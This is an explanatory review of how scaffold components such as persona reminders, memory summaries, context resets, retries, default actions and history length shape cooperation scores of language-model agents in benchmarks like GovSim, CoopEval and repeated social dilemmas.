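# Scaffold Sensitivity in Agent Cooperation Benchmarks: Ablation and Reporting

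## Agents, scaffolds and cooperation scores

A cooperation benchmark for language-model agents places several agents in a game or a small simulated society and records how far they act for their common good. A language model cannot take such a test on its own, because it only turns input text into output text and keeps nothing between calls. To have it fish, vote or bargain for twelve simulated months, researchers write a program around it that describes the situation, stores past events, prompts the model for a decision and passes the reply to the game. This program is the scaffold, which many authors call the harness. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools, control loop and retries that make a model into an agent. The benchmark scores the model and scaffold together, as a model–scaffold system.

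Most cooperation benchmarks use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

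Coordination games such as the stag hunt are difficult for a different reason. Two hunters do best by hunting the stag together, and neither gains by deserting the other, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The main obstacle is competence, because each player has to recognize the better outcome and expect the other to recognize it too. Tewolde and colleagues also ran this game, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly struggled to coordinate on the stag, which greed does not explain. A cooperation score, meaning any number that a benchmark reports as cooperation, can therefore be low because the agents are greedy or because they lack the competence to coordinate.

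### One month in GovSim

The running example is GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test whether agents can sustain a shared resource. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program removes all the catches at once. If the agents request more than the lake holds, the program distributes the fish unit by unit at random until none remain. The agents then learn how much each one caught, and they talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run is one complete episode of the game and lasts at most twelve months.

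The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch from which the stock can recover by the next month. For a present stock h and regrowth rule g, it is the largest x for which g(h − x) ≥ h. Because the remaining fish double each month, the threshold is half the stock, which is 50 tons in a full lake, or 10 per agent. Small excesses compound quickly. If all five agents take 12 tons each from a full lake, 40 remain and regrow to 80. If they do the same the next month, 20 remain and regrow to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons, but the lake has only 40.

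At the harvest, the model receives a single prompt. It first casts the model as John, a fisherman with four named colleagues, sets out the rules, and gives each fisherman the goal of optimizing his income over many months. It then gives a place, a date and a list of John's "key memories", which include the current stock. It ends with a question about how many tons to catch and a request to think step by step and put the number after the word "Answer". The rules and the stock come from the game, while the scaffold supplies the persona, the choice of memories, the request for reasoning and the code that looks for a number in the reply. Piatti and colleagues tried not to prime the agents for either greed or cooperation. However, the worked example in the rules shows a sustainable month, in which five fishermen take 30 tons out of 90 and the lake refills to 100, although an example of an overfished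 month would have been equally accurate.

In the discussion, a mayor reads out each agent's catch. The scaffold prompts one agent for a message, a yes or no on whether the conversation is over, and the name of the next speaker, then prompts that speaker. Afterwards it prompts each agent for what it needs to remember from the conversation for its planning, and it can later prompt the agent to draw broader insights from its stored memories. The scaffold saves these replies to memory and includes them as dated lines in later prompts. Suppose the five agents agree in January on a limit of 10 tons each. When the model decides in February, its only record of that agreement is what the scaffold saved and included in the prompt. Piatti and colleagues estimate that a full twelve-month run uses about 680,000 input tokens (word fragments) and 124,000 output tokens.

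The talk itself earns nothing. GovSim's measures come from the stock and the catches:

- Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above the collapse level, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve.
- Total gain is what an agent catches over the run. Efficiency compares the group's catch with the most that it could have taken sustainably.
- Equality describes how evenly the agents share the catch, and over-usage how often single harvests exceed the sustainable level.

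These measures can give different results for the same agents. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both survived every run, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught an average of 108.8 tons each, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4o's caught 71.4. Judged by survival alone, the two are equally cooperative, even though GPT-4o's agents left a large part of the sustainable catch in the water. At the bottom of the table, the weaker models have a gain of exactly 20 tons and a survival time of one month, which is what five agents each get if they empty a full lake at once. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which uses a game on the same pattern, agents of equal power kept the pool near capacity.

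Each of these numbers comes from a configuration, the complete set of scaffold, model, sampling and environment settings in a run. GovSim's configuration includes the prompts, the memory routine, the exact model version, a sampling temperature of zero (the model always takes its most likely next token), five agents and a twelve-month limit. Stabilizing interventions are parts of a scaffold that serve mainly to keep an agent coherent over a long run. GovSim has at least one, since Piatti and colleagues put the full rules into every prompt for consistency. Other common ones are summarized memory, context resets and automatic retries.

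An ablation removes, replaces or varies one component while keeping the rest fixed, to measure what that component contributes. Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion between agents for the four models with a survival rate above 10%, and found that the agents overused the resource by 22% compared with runs in which they could talk.

### The agent as a composition

Concordia, an open-source platform for simulating groups of language-model agents, comes with a compact way of writing all this down. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define an agent's policy as

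π ≡ LLM(f(o)).

Here o is the observation, the text that the environment sends to the agent, such as "there are 100 tons of fish in the lake". The scaffolding function f turns that text into a prompt. LLM is the model, which maps the prompt to a probability distribution over possible replies. The policy π is the resulting rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the contest for which Smith and colleagues wrote this definition, entrants submitted only f, and the organizers ran every entry on the same model.

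The model receives only f(o), so it cannot respond to anything in o that f leaves out. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolding functions therefore have different policies, and an observer who sees only their behavior cannot tell whether a change came from the model or the scaffolding.

The formula simplifies the code it describes. A scaffolding function with persistent memory depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so the same lake of 100 tons yields one prompt in January and another in June. The model can also run inside the scaffolding function. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes a Concordia agent as a set of components that query its memory and call the language model to summarize and reason, so the model writes part of the prompt. The formula also omits the code that parses the model's reply or asks for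 a second attempt.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a feedback loop. The scaffold holds the agent's state, shows the model a selection from it, takes the model's action and the environment's response, and computes the next state. The model remembers only what the scaffold injects and can correct errors only through feedback that the scaffold passes on. The paper's evidence comes from coding and other task benchmarks, where agents have no motive to defect, but the loop is the same in a cooperation benchmark such as a fishing game.

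### What a score can describe

Piatti and colleagues define a simulation as a function of the set of agents, the language model, the agent architecture (the scaffold) and the dynamics of the environment (the rules of the game). A survival time of twelve months depends on all four, but readers may attribute it to any one of them alone.

GovSim's results give reasons to doubt that the score measures a model's disposition, meaning a tendency to cooperate that it would carry from one setting to another. The benchmark's fishery, pasture and polluted-river scenarios use the same arithmetic in different words, but GPT-4-turbo survived in 100% of the fishery runs, 20% of the pollution runs and none of the pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves a single quantity, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass to track. That explanation is plausible,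 and it would mean that the gap reflects reasoning more than willingness to cooperate. In a separate test, they asked the models to choose a harvest without a group, and none chose the sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. To support a claim about disposition, a score would have to stay similar across wordings and scaffolds, which five runs in one scaffold cannot show.

A score read as a property of the model–scaffold system claims less and stands on firmer ground. Zhang and colleagues argue that people read agent scores as facts about the model, about progress on the benchmark or about the agent as a whole, and that only the reading about the whole agent is well defined without further work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, offer a check for anyone who wants to say more about the model. List the decisions that the benchmark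 claims to measure, then see whether the scaffold leaves all of them to the model. If it does not, either hand the missing decisions back or label the score as one for the system. Their example is a data-extraction benchmark, far from cooperation, whose scaffold did the retrying, the removal of duplicates and the submitting by itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. (A scorer that never compared the answers with the truth was the other half of the problem.)

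GovSim leaves more to the model than that, since the model decides how much to catch and writes the messages. In one experiment, however, the scaffold took over some of the model's work. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. They call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?". In the fishery, Claude-3 Haiku's survival time rose from one month to the full twelve. The added sentence gives the agent the result of a calculation it would otherwise have to do itself, and in the same paper the models that were better at this calculation also survived longer. Long survival with this hint is therefore good evidence that the system can keep to a limit, but much weaker evidence that the model can work out what the limit should be.

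On the third reading, the score is a fact about the game. *Kant-Q* (2026) separates the rules from the agent by reimplementing the fishery for a simple learning algorithm that stores its choices in a table, with no persona, conversation or language model. The five learners sustain the fish stock for all twelve months and take 120 tons each, the most the rules allow. Players can therefore cooperate in this game without a scaffold of the kind described here, so an early collapse has to be explained by something about the agents.

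### Where the game ends and the scaffold begins

CoopEval is the clearest example of changes to the game itself. Tewolde and colleagues kept the same six models and set of social dilemmas, told every model to maximize its own points, and varied the institutions under which they played. With a contract, players can agree to binding transfers of points that depend on what they do. If a contract in the prisoner's dilemma above makes any defector give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. A mediator is a third party to whom players may delegate their move. If it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, delegating never leaves a player worse off than choosing its own move.

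The models averaged 0.072 without any such mechanism, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation. These gains came without making the models more prosocial. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* aims to redesign the interaction and leave the agents' goals alone, whereas a prompt that asks for prosocial behavior helps only if the people who run the agents choose to include it.

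This contrast suggests a rough test. A change belongs to the scaffold if, with a plain script in place of the agent, it would not affect the options, the payoffs or what a player can find out. A persona, a request to think step by step and a periodic summary of memories are all scaffold by this test. A contract is not, because the script would have to pay too, and neither are the doubling of the fish and the collapse below 5 tons. The universalization sentence is scaffold because it follows from the rules and the stock, which the player already has. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence from its version of GovSim for a similar reason, since it would supply the reasoning that a coordination method should produce.

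Some components belong partly to the game and partly to the scaffold. In GovSim, the chance to talk is a rule of the game, but the order of speakers and the notes agents take afterwards are part of the scaffold. Access to past moves is harder to classify. Game theory treats what players can observe as part of the game, yet agents in CoopEval's repeated games see only the last three rounds, a limit that a designer could also set to save space in the prompt. Contracts are only partly a matter of rules, because CoopEval's agents draft the proposals and vote on them. The benefit of mechanisms such as contracts and mediation also varies by model. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.868 and GPT-4o averaged 0.243.

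Cooperation scores can differ between studies for several reasons. If one study reports twelve months of survival and another reports four, the second may have used a weaker model, a shorter memory, a different prompt or no discussion, or its lake may have regrown more slowly. With only a few runs in each study, the difference may also be due to chance.

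## Stabilizing interventions and how they can change a cooperation score

Over a long run, a language-model agent tends to slip out of its role, lose track of earlier events, or reply in a form that the program cannot read. Behavioral drift is a change in the agent's behavior over a long run that the task does not call for. Stabilizing interventions limit this drift or keep the run going despite it. Most of them change the prompt for the agent's next decision, and one replaces the decision itself, so they can also change how cooperative the agent looks.

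An agent's self-description does not reliably show whether its behavior has drifted. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assigned seven models personas with different degrees of ADHD symptoms and had each one talk with a neutral partner for 18 turns. The models' answers to a symptom questionnaire about themselves barely changed between turn 6 and turn 18. Over the same turns, ratings by three judge models fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale for the persona with the strongest symptoms and by 2.4 points for the moderate one. A fishing agent could likewise keep describing itself as careful while its catches grow.

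### Repeating the persona or the goal

The simplest stabilizer repeats the role, goal or rules in the prompt, either at every call, as GovSim does with its rules, or at intervals. On one account of drift, the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, and repeating it places it close to the next decision. The effect on cooperation should depend on what the reminder says. A reminder to optimize income over many months favors restraint because it draws attention to the future of the lake, while a reminder to play a ruthless trader discourages it.

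*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared several versions of this method in conversations about a school day rather than in a game. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms. Each model played each symptom intensity 25 times under each of six conditions, which gave 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54.

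The conditions differed in the timing and content of the interventions. On the static schedule, the scaffold intervened after the second, fourth and sixth of the seven checkpoints. On the adaptive schedule, it intervened whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its value at the first checkpoint. The content was either the complete persona, a fixed two-sentence reminder to follow it, or a new instruction from a separate monitor model that was shown which symptoms had faded.

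| Condition | Mean score, first to last checkpoint | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Static reminder | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Adaptive reminder | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Static full persona | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Adaptive full persona | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Adaptive, behavior-specific instruction | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Leins and colleagues found that adaptive timing had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule and triggered at least as many reminders and persona repetitions. Repeating the full persona worked better than the short reminder in the pooled data, but the difference was not significant within either symptom level.

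The 87% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the monitor received the agent's ratings on the same 18 items that later served as the outcome. The monitor may have taught the agent to score well on the scale without making the portrayal more faithful. A cooperation benchmark could have the same problem if a monitor compared each agent's catch with the sustainable share and wrote a correction. The scaffold would then be producing the restraint that the benchmark is meant to measure.

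Leins and colleagues also warn that "stability is not validity." Their adaptive conditions used the agent's behavior in the first four turns as the reference, so an agent that began with a poor portrayal would be helped to maintain it. In a fishing game, an agent that misread its role in January could act consistently on that misreading until December.

### Summaries and self-written memory

Few scaffolds can include the full history in every prompt, so most use a summary written by the model, notes written by the agent, or past entries selected by importance. The agent's next decision then depends on what these records keep. Suppose the agents have agreed to catch 10 tons each and one of them takes 30. A summary might read "one member took three times the agreed limit" or "the group discussed catches and renewed its commitment to 10 tons." An agent that reads the second version has no reason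 to retaliate or protect itself. That version therefore favors cooperation in the short run, though it may leave the group open to exploitation by the same agent next month. A summary that emphasized the breach would have the opposite effect.

An agent's memory can strongly affect its behavior. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of fifty agents that wrote their own memories and talked to one another with no assigned goal. At saved checkpoints, they swapped either the persona prompts or the memories of two agents and gave the altered copies personality tests. Across twenty pairs, both swaps moved the recipient's scores about 60% of the way toward the donor's, and memory had a slightly larger effect than persona. When the researchers restarted the world with two agents' memory and conversation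 state swapped, the recipients behaved like their donors from the next turn. All twenty pairs shared one donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so memories from a less extreme agent might have less influence.

Adding memory does not necessarily make an agent more consistent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elder-Sim* with simulated older adults and care workers. They gave six agents ten scenarios five times each and measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when items meant to capture the same trait agree. Adding short-term and long-term memory together raised alpha from 0.702 to 0.706, a negligible change. Adding a structured model of each person's beliefs, which linked life history to typical thoughts and reactions, raised it to 0.892. Memory did make the characters easier to tell apart, with accuracy rising from 83.3% to 88.9%.

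Adding memory to a scaffold can lower an agent's score on long practical tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They compared a plain loop of reasoning and action with a scaffold that added a scratchpad, where the agent could save notes that then appeared in the prompt at every turn. On tasks that take a person more than half an hour, the scratchpad did not improve any model's score for completed subtasks. Khanal and colleagues count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, but the division is rough because three models lost the same rounded 0.03 and only two of them count as worse off. Other models had larger drops, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58.

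Their explanation is that writing notes used up steps and the growing scratchpad used up space in the prompt. This may not be a problem in a fishing game, since GovSim collects notes between harvests without using any of the agent's turns. The plain loop also showed the model its conversation history, so the experiment tested adding notes to a record the model already had, whereas in GovSim the saved memories are the only record.

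Some scaffolds let an agent edit its own role as well as its notes. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated desert where 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, need water to survive. Each agent has a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy that it can revise. The agent scores its new memories for importance, and when the total reaches a threshold, the scaffold shows it both profiles and prompts it to say whether it has changed. Ng and colleagues call the difference between the first profile and a later one "identity drift". In their pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

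The threshold is a scaffold setting, and the results varied with it. In separate runs of 40 time steps, five agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The ruthless characters gained a net two boundaries that protect others at 40, two at 80 and none at 150. One run per threshold and eight revised profiles in all are too few to establish a trend. The measure also covers only what agents write about themselves, and an agent that promises not to harm others may keep attacking them. Ng and colleagues point out that showing the model the two profiles side by side may imply that a change was expected, and they have not yet run the same world without personas.

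### Context resets

A context reset discards the conversation so far and restarts the model with a fresh prompt, usually with a short note on the state of the task. Khanal and colleagues propose resets for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent's tool calls lose any coherent pattern. Their detector, which checks for disorder in the last few calls, flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest tasks. They suggest saving progress and continuing from the last verified point, but they did not test this.

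In a social dilemma, a handover note should record who kept promises and who broke them. If it lists the stock and the month but omits this history, the agent no longer knows how its partners have behaved. It may then resume cooperating with a defector it was punishing, which raises the score, or stop returning a favor, which lowers it. A reset in the middle of a run also shortens the history that the agent can see, and history length itself affects cooperation.

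### Retries and default actions

When the scaffold cannot find a valid action in a model's reply, it usually prompts the model again. At a temperature of zero, which GovSim uses, the same prompt should produce much the same reply, so a retry is unlikely to help unless the scaffold also changes the prompt. Adding "Answer with a number only" is fairly harmless, although it may cut short the reasoning that leads to the number. If the retries run out, many scaffolds insert an action of their own.

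Benchmarks differ in how they handle invalid actions. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition between language-model agents, includes a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an invalid action gets no retry and becomes "cooperate." This makes some sense as a penalty, because a lone cooperator does badly. But it is misleading as a record of cooperation, since an agent that wrote only nonsense would appear to cooperate perfectly. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which also uses games with partly conflicting interests, instead scores the whole episode zero if an action is missing or invalid, so a formatting fault looks like poor social behavior.

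Other scaffolds substitute a neutral-sounding label or no action at all. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) allows up to ten attempts and then records the choice "GREEN" as a safe default. Formatting errors in that simulation were markedly more common in the first round, so the default choices would tend to appear while the other players are forming their first impressions. In *MICROVERSE*, an agent that misses its deadline waits. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, can cancel an action that fails its final check and log the failure in the agent's history, where it may influence later choices.

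The code that parses the reply can also record the wrong action without reporting an error. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program takes the first standalone A or B in the reply and defaults to B if there is none. This tolerates extra prose, but it would count "A fair outcome needs trust, so I choose B" as A.

The default used for unreadable replies can greatly distort a result. In a hypothetical version of GovSim, an unreadable reply counts as a harvest of zero, and each of the five agents wants 12 tons every month from a lake that holds 100. If the program can read every reply, the fish run out in the third month. If one reply is unreadable each month, the group takes only 48 tons, and the remaining 52 double, which refills the lake before the next month.

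This run lasts all twelve months with no overuse. The average gain is 115.2 tons out of a possible 120, more than GPT-4-turbo's agents caught in the real benchmark. Yet no agent showed restraint, since each asked for more than its sustainable share whenever the program could read its answer. If the same agent's answer is unreadable every month, that agent ends with nothing while the others have 144 tons each, and GovSim's equality measure would detect the problem. But if the unreadable answers rotate among the agents, each ends with 108 or 120 tons and all the measures look good.

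The result depends on the default and on how often the scaffold uses it. With a default of 10 tons, the group would take 58 tons and the lake would still be empty in the third month. If the default were zero but a reply was unreadable only every second month, starting in the first, the collapse would come in the fourth month instead of the third. One unreadable reply in five is also a high failure rate. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues lost 0.77% of their single-turn conversations and 2.14% of their 18-turn conversations to connection faults and malformed output.

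Even a rare substitution can change how the other agents behave, because they see its result. In GovSim, the mayor would announce that John caught nothing, and the others might praise his restraint, follow his example or decide that more is left for them. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a documentation standard for simulations with language-model agents, therefore asks authors to state what the other agents observe after a failure, along with the retry policy, the substitute action and the failure rate.

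### Nudges from a moderator or operator

A nudge is a message from outside the agent meant to get it back on course. In the experiments by Khanal and colleagues, the scaffold sent up to three corrective messages when a model replied with text but no tool call, and then ended the episode. Messages of this kind only prompt the model to act. A moderator in a fishing game could go further by reminding the group that the stock is falling, which would make the future more prominent in the next decision and probably encourage restraint. An operator who urged an agent to catch up with its competitors would discourage restraint.

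The timing of an intervention can bias the result even if its wording is neutral, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. If an operator sends a message only when the stock drops below 30 tons, only the runs closest to collapse receive help, and the reported survival rate reflects the operator's help as well as the agents' behavior. The transcript may also omit this help. Leins and colleagues delivered each intervention as a temporary message that the conversation partner never saw and the scaffold did not save in the transcript. This was sensible in their experiment because it kept the interventions from accumulating in the conversation, but anyone who read only the transcript would have thought the agent was stable without help.

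### How strong is the evidence for bias?

These interventions can bias a cooperation score in four ways. The evidence is strongest for the most direct one, in which the added text tells agents how to cooperate. The universalization sentence that kept Claude-3 Haiku's agents fishing for the full twelve months nearly did this, though it only gave them a safe limit and didn't order them to respect it. A monitor or moderator that supplied the same information during a run could plausibly have a similar effect.

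The claim that a summary can hide a betrayal, and so prevent retaliation, is an inference. Alisch and colleagues showed that memory influences behavior, but their agents did not face a dilemma. Experiments that vary how many past rounds agents can see come closer to testing the claim, but they remove the oldest rounds rather than describe a recent one in softer words. A direct test would give agents summaries of the same history with and without the betrayal, and compare their next moves.

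Action substitution has a firmer basis. *MINDGAMES* documents a cooperative default in an actual social dilemma, and such a default determines the recorded move by construction. How much these defaults have changed published cooperation scores is less certain, because that depends on failure rates and on how the other agents react. The fishing example above is a calculation, not a measurement of this effect.

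Stabilizers might make agents more alike, for instance because they all read the same reminder or shared summary, but the evidence for this effect is the weakest. It would matter because similar agents make similar mistakes. Suppose five agents each catch 9 tons on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the total catch has a standard deviation of about 4.5 tons and exceeds the safe limit of 50 in about 13% of months. If they all make the same error, the standard deviation is 10 tons and the total exceeds the limit in about 31% of months. But in a stag hunt, similarity would help, because players who err in the same direction still end up at the same place.

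Stabilizers may not make agents more alike. In Elder-Sim, memory made the characters easier to distinguish. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues cite earlier work in which models drifted toward an "average persona" over time. If this drift is common, repeating the persona prompt would preserve differences between agents that would otherwise disappear.

### The case for keeping stabilizers

An agent that has lost track of the situation does not reveal its disposition either. If it empties the lake because the agreement has dropped out of its prompt, its catch is evidence of forgetting and only weak evidence of greed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue more generally that if the agents in a simulation are unstable, the resulting patterns may be artifacts of model inconsistency rather than social phenomena. Deployed agents also run with memory, reminders and retries, so a benchmark that removes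 all of these would measure a system that few people use.

This is a good argument for having stabilizers, but it supports some better than others. Repeating the rules or keeping an accurate record of past catches gives the agent information it already had. A retry that asks for a readable number still lets the model choose the number. A summary that interprets other agents' motives adds something new, and a default harvest of zero takes the decision away from the model. The deployment argument has a similar limit. It justifies testing an agent with the stabilizers it will actually have, and a company's purchasing agent may have quite different ones from a simulated fisherman.

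Removing stabilizers would not provide a neutral baseline, because agents can drift consistently in one direction. In both studies of student and ADHD personas, pronounced traits faded as the conversation went on. If a selfish persona fades in the same way, an agent without reminders could become more cooperative than its instructions specify. A reminder would then lower the cooperation score while making the agent more faithful to its role.

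## Memory length and explicit reasoning in repeated social dilemmas

In CoopEval's repeated games, an agent can see at most three past rounds when it decides. Changing this limit, called the history length, can change whether a model looks cooperative.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most of the language-model agents they tested cooperated less when they could see more of the past. Theory gives no obvious reason to expect this. If players can see past moves and expect the game to go on, they can punish a betrayal later, and that threat can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

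They ran seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 300 and the cooperator nothing.
- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
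- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher one loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but betraying a cooperator can bring 20.

All players in a run were copies of one model. The prompt included the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, a 99% chance of another round, the goal of maximizing total long-run payoff, and a request for brief reasoning before the move. A betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 100 points once and risks 100 points in each of about 99 expected later rounds, so a selfish player has good reason to cooperate whether it sees two past rounds or 80.

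Liu and colleagues ran every combination of model, game and history length three times with different random seeds, for up to 500 rounds. The 378,000 reasoning traces they report match 756 runs of exactly 500 rounds. If each run had a 1% chance of ending after every round, the average run would have lasted only about 100 rounds, so the 99% chance of continuing was probably stated in the prompt but not applied.

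### Cooperation at different history lengths

Most agents defected when they had no history. A round or two of history usually raised cooperation sharply, but cooperation tended to fall again beyond about five rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions with two visible rounds and 20.6% with eighty. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its average payoff per round fell from 8.59 to 5.19 points.

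Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "memory cursed" and the other 10, where cooperation stayed at or above 95%, as "memory immune". The division is rough. It has to leave out the shortest histories, where even the immune models often defected, and it counts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game as immune although its cooperation rate fell to 90.2% at ten rounds. The cursed group includes both GPT-OSS-20B's collapse and a three-point decline by Mistral-7B in the Trust Game.

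History length can also reverse the order of two models. The table gives cooperation rates in the Trust Game.

| Model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 21.3% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
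| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 8.6% | 3.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B is 55 points more cooperative than Mistral-7B with two visible rounds, but 27 points less cooperative with eighty. Standard deviations across runs are below 5 points at both lengths, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mistral-7B rises from sixth place to second because cooperation falls sharply in the models above it, not because its own increases. The Traveler's Dilemma has a similar reversal, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B leads Mistral-7B 88.9% to 25.2% at two rounds but trails it 8.0% to 16.6% at eighty. A benchmark that fixed the history at either length would give a clear ranking, but readers could not tell that it depended on this setting.

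The agents' reasoning suggests how the decline happens. With two visible rounds, a defection soon disappears from the prompt, and Gemma-3-12B sometimes tried cooperating again to break a run of mutual defection. With eighty visible rounds, it stays there for eighty rounds, along with every retaliation that followed. By round 256 of one such game, Gemma-3-12B had concluded that its opponent always defected and that it should do the same.

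### Replacing the visible history

The decline might come from the prompt's length, since models often handle long inputs less well, or from the history's content. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced the oldest ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. They kept between 2 and 78 of the latest real rounds and tested five models.

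With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36.3%, and Mistral-7B rose from 34.8% to 45.4%. Most of the benefit disappeared as the share of real rounds grew, and with forty real rounds, Llama-4-Scout fell to 11.6%.

This rules out prompt length as a sufficient cause, because an equally long prompt with different contents produced high cooperation. Length may still have an effect. The invented rounds also gave the model a pattern of moves to continue and 78 pieces of evidence that its partner was reliable, which may be why Llama-3.3-70B cooperated far more with the invented history than with just two real rounds (50.8%). A history of neutral filler would isolate length better.

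A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma shows more clearly how the content of the history affects cooperation. Its invented rounds mixed mutual cooperation with mutual defection, in proportions taken from the agents' actual choices. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of decisions after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%, while the two Llama models stayed near 100% with both histories.

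### Unequal memory

When both players have long memories, it is hard to tell whether each has become less willing to cooperate or is responding to a hostile partner. Liu and colleagues therefore paired a Trust Game player with a memory of two rounds with one who had a memory of eighty. The long-memory player cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rates were 32.3% for the short-memory player and 4.2% for the long-memory player.

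A shared history of bad play cannot by itself explain this gap, since both players took part in the same rounds. The players' roles might, however. The printed rules reward betrayal differently in the two roles, and the reported results always give the short memory to Player 1. (The game as run may have differed from these rules, which allow a pair to average at most 10 points each, whereas the reward table has an average of 10.03 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.)

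The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all three players face the same payoffs. In groups of one short-memory player and two long-memory players, the short-memory player contributed 37.7% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 5.0% for the long-memory players. With Mistral-7B, the rates were 70.6% and 48.8%. The gap was only 5 points for Gemma-3-12B, 1 point for Llama-4-Scout and zero for Llama-3.3-70B, which almost always contributed.

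Liu and colleagues also argue that long-memory agents spread distrust to the rest of the group, but the evidence is mixed. Replacing short-memory players with long-memory ones steadily lowered contributions by Mistral-7B. Llama-4-Scout's group contributed 82.6% of the time with three short-memory players, 90.1% with one short-memory and two long-memory players, and 45.8% with three long-memory players.

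### Removing explicit reasoning

The prompts in the main experiment asked for up to 500 words of reasoning. In another version, Liu and colleagues asked for the action alone. At eighty rounds, the largest differences were in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of decisions with reasoning and 100% without it, and in the Traveler's Dilemma, where Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 8.0% with reasoning and 85.2% without it.

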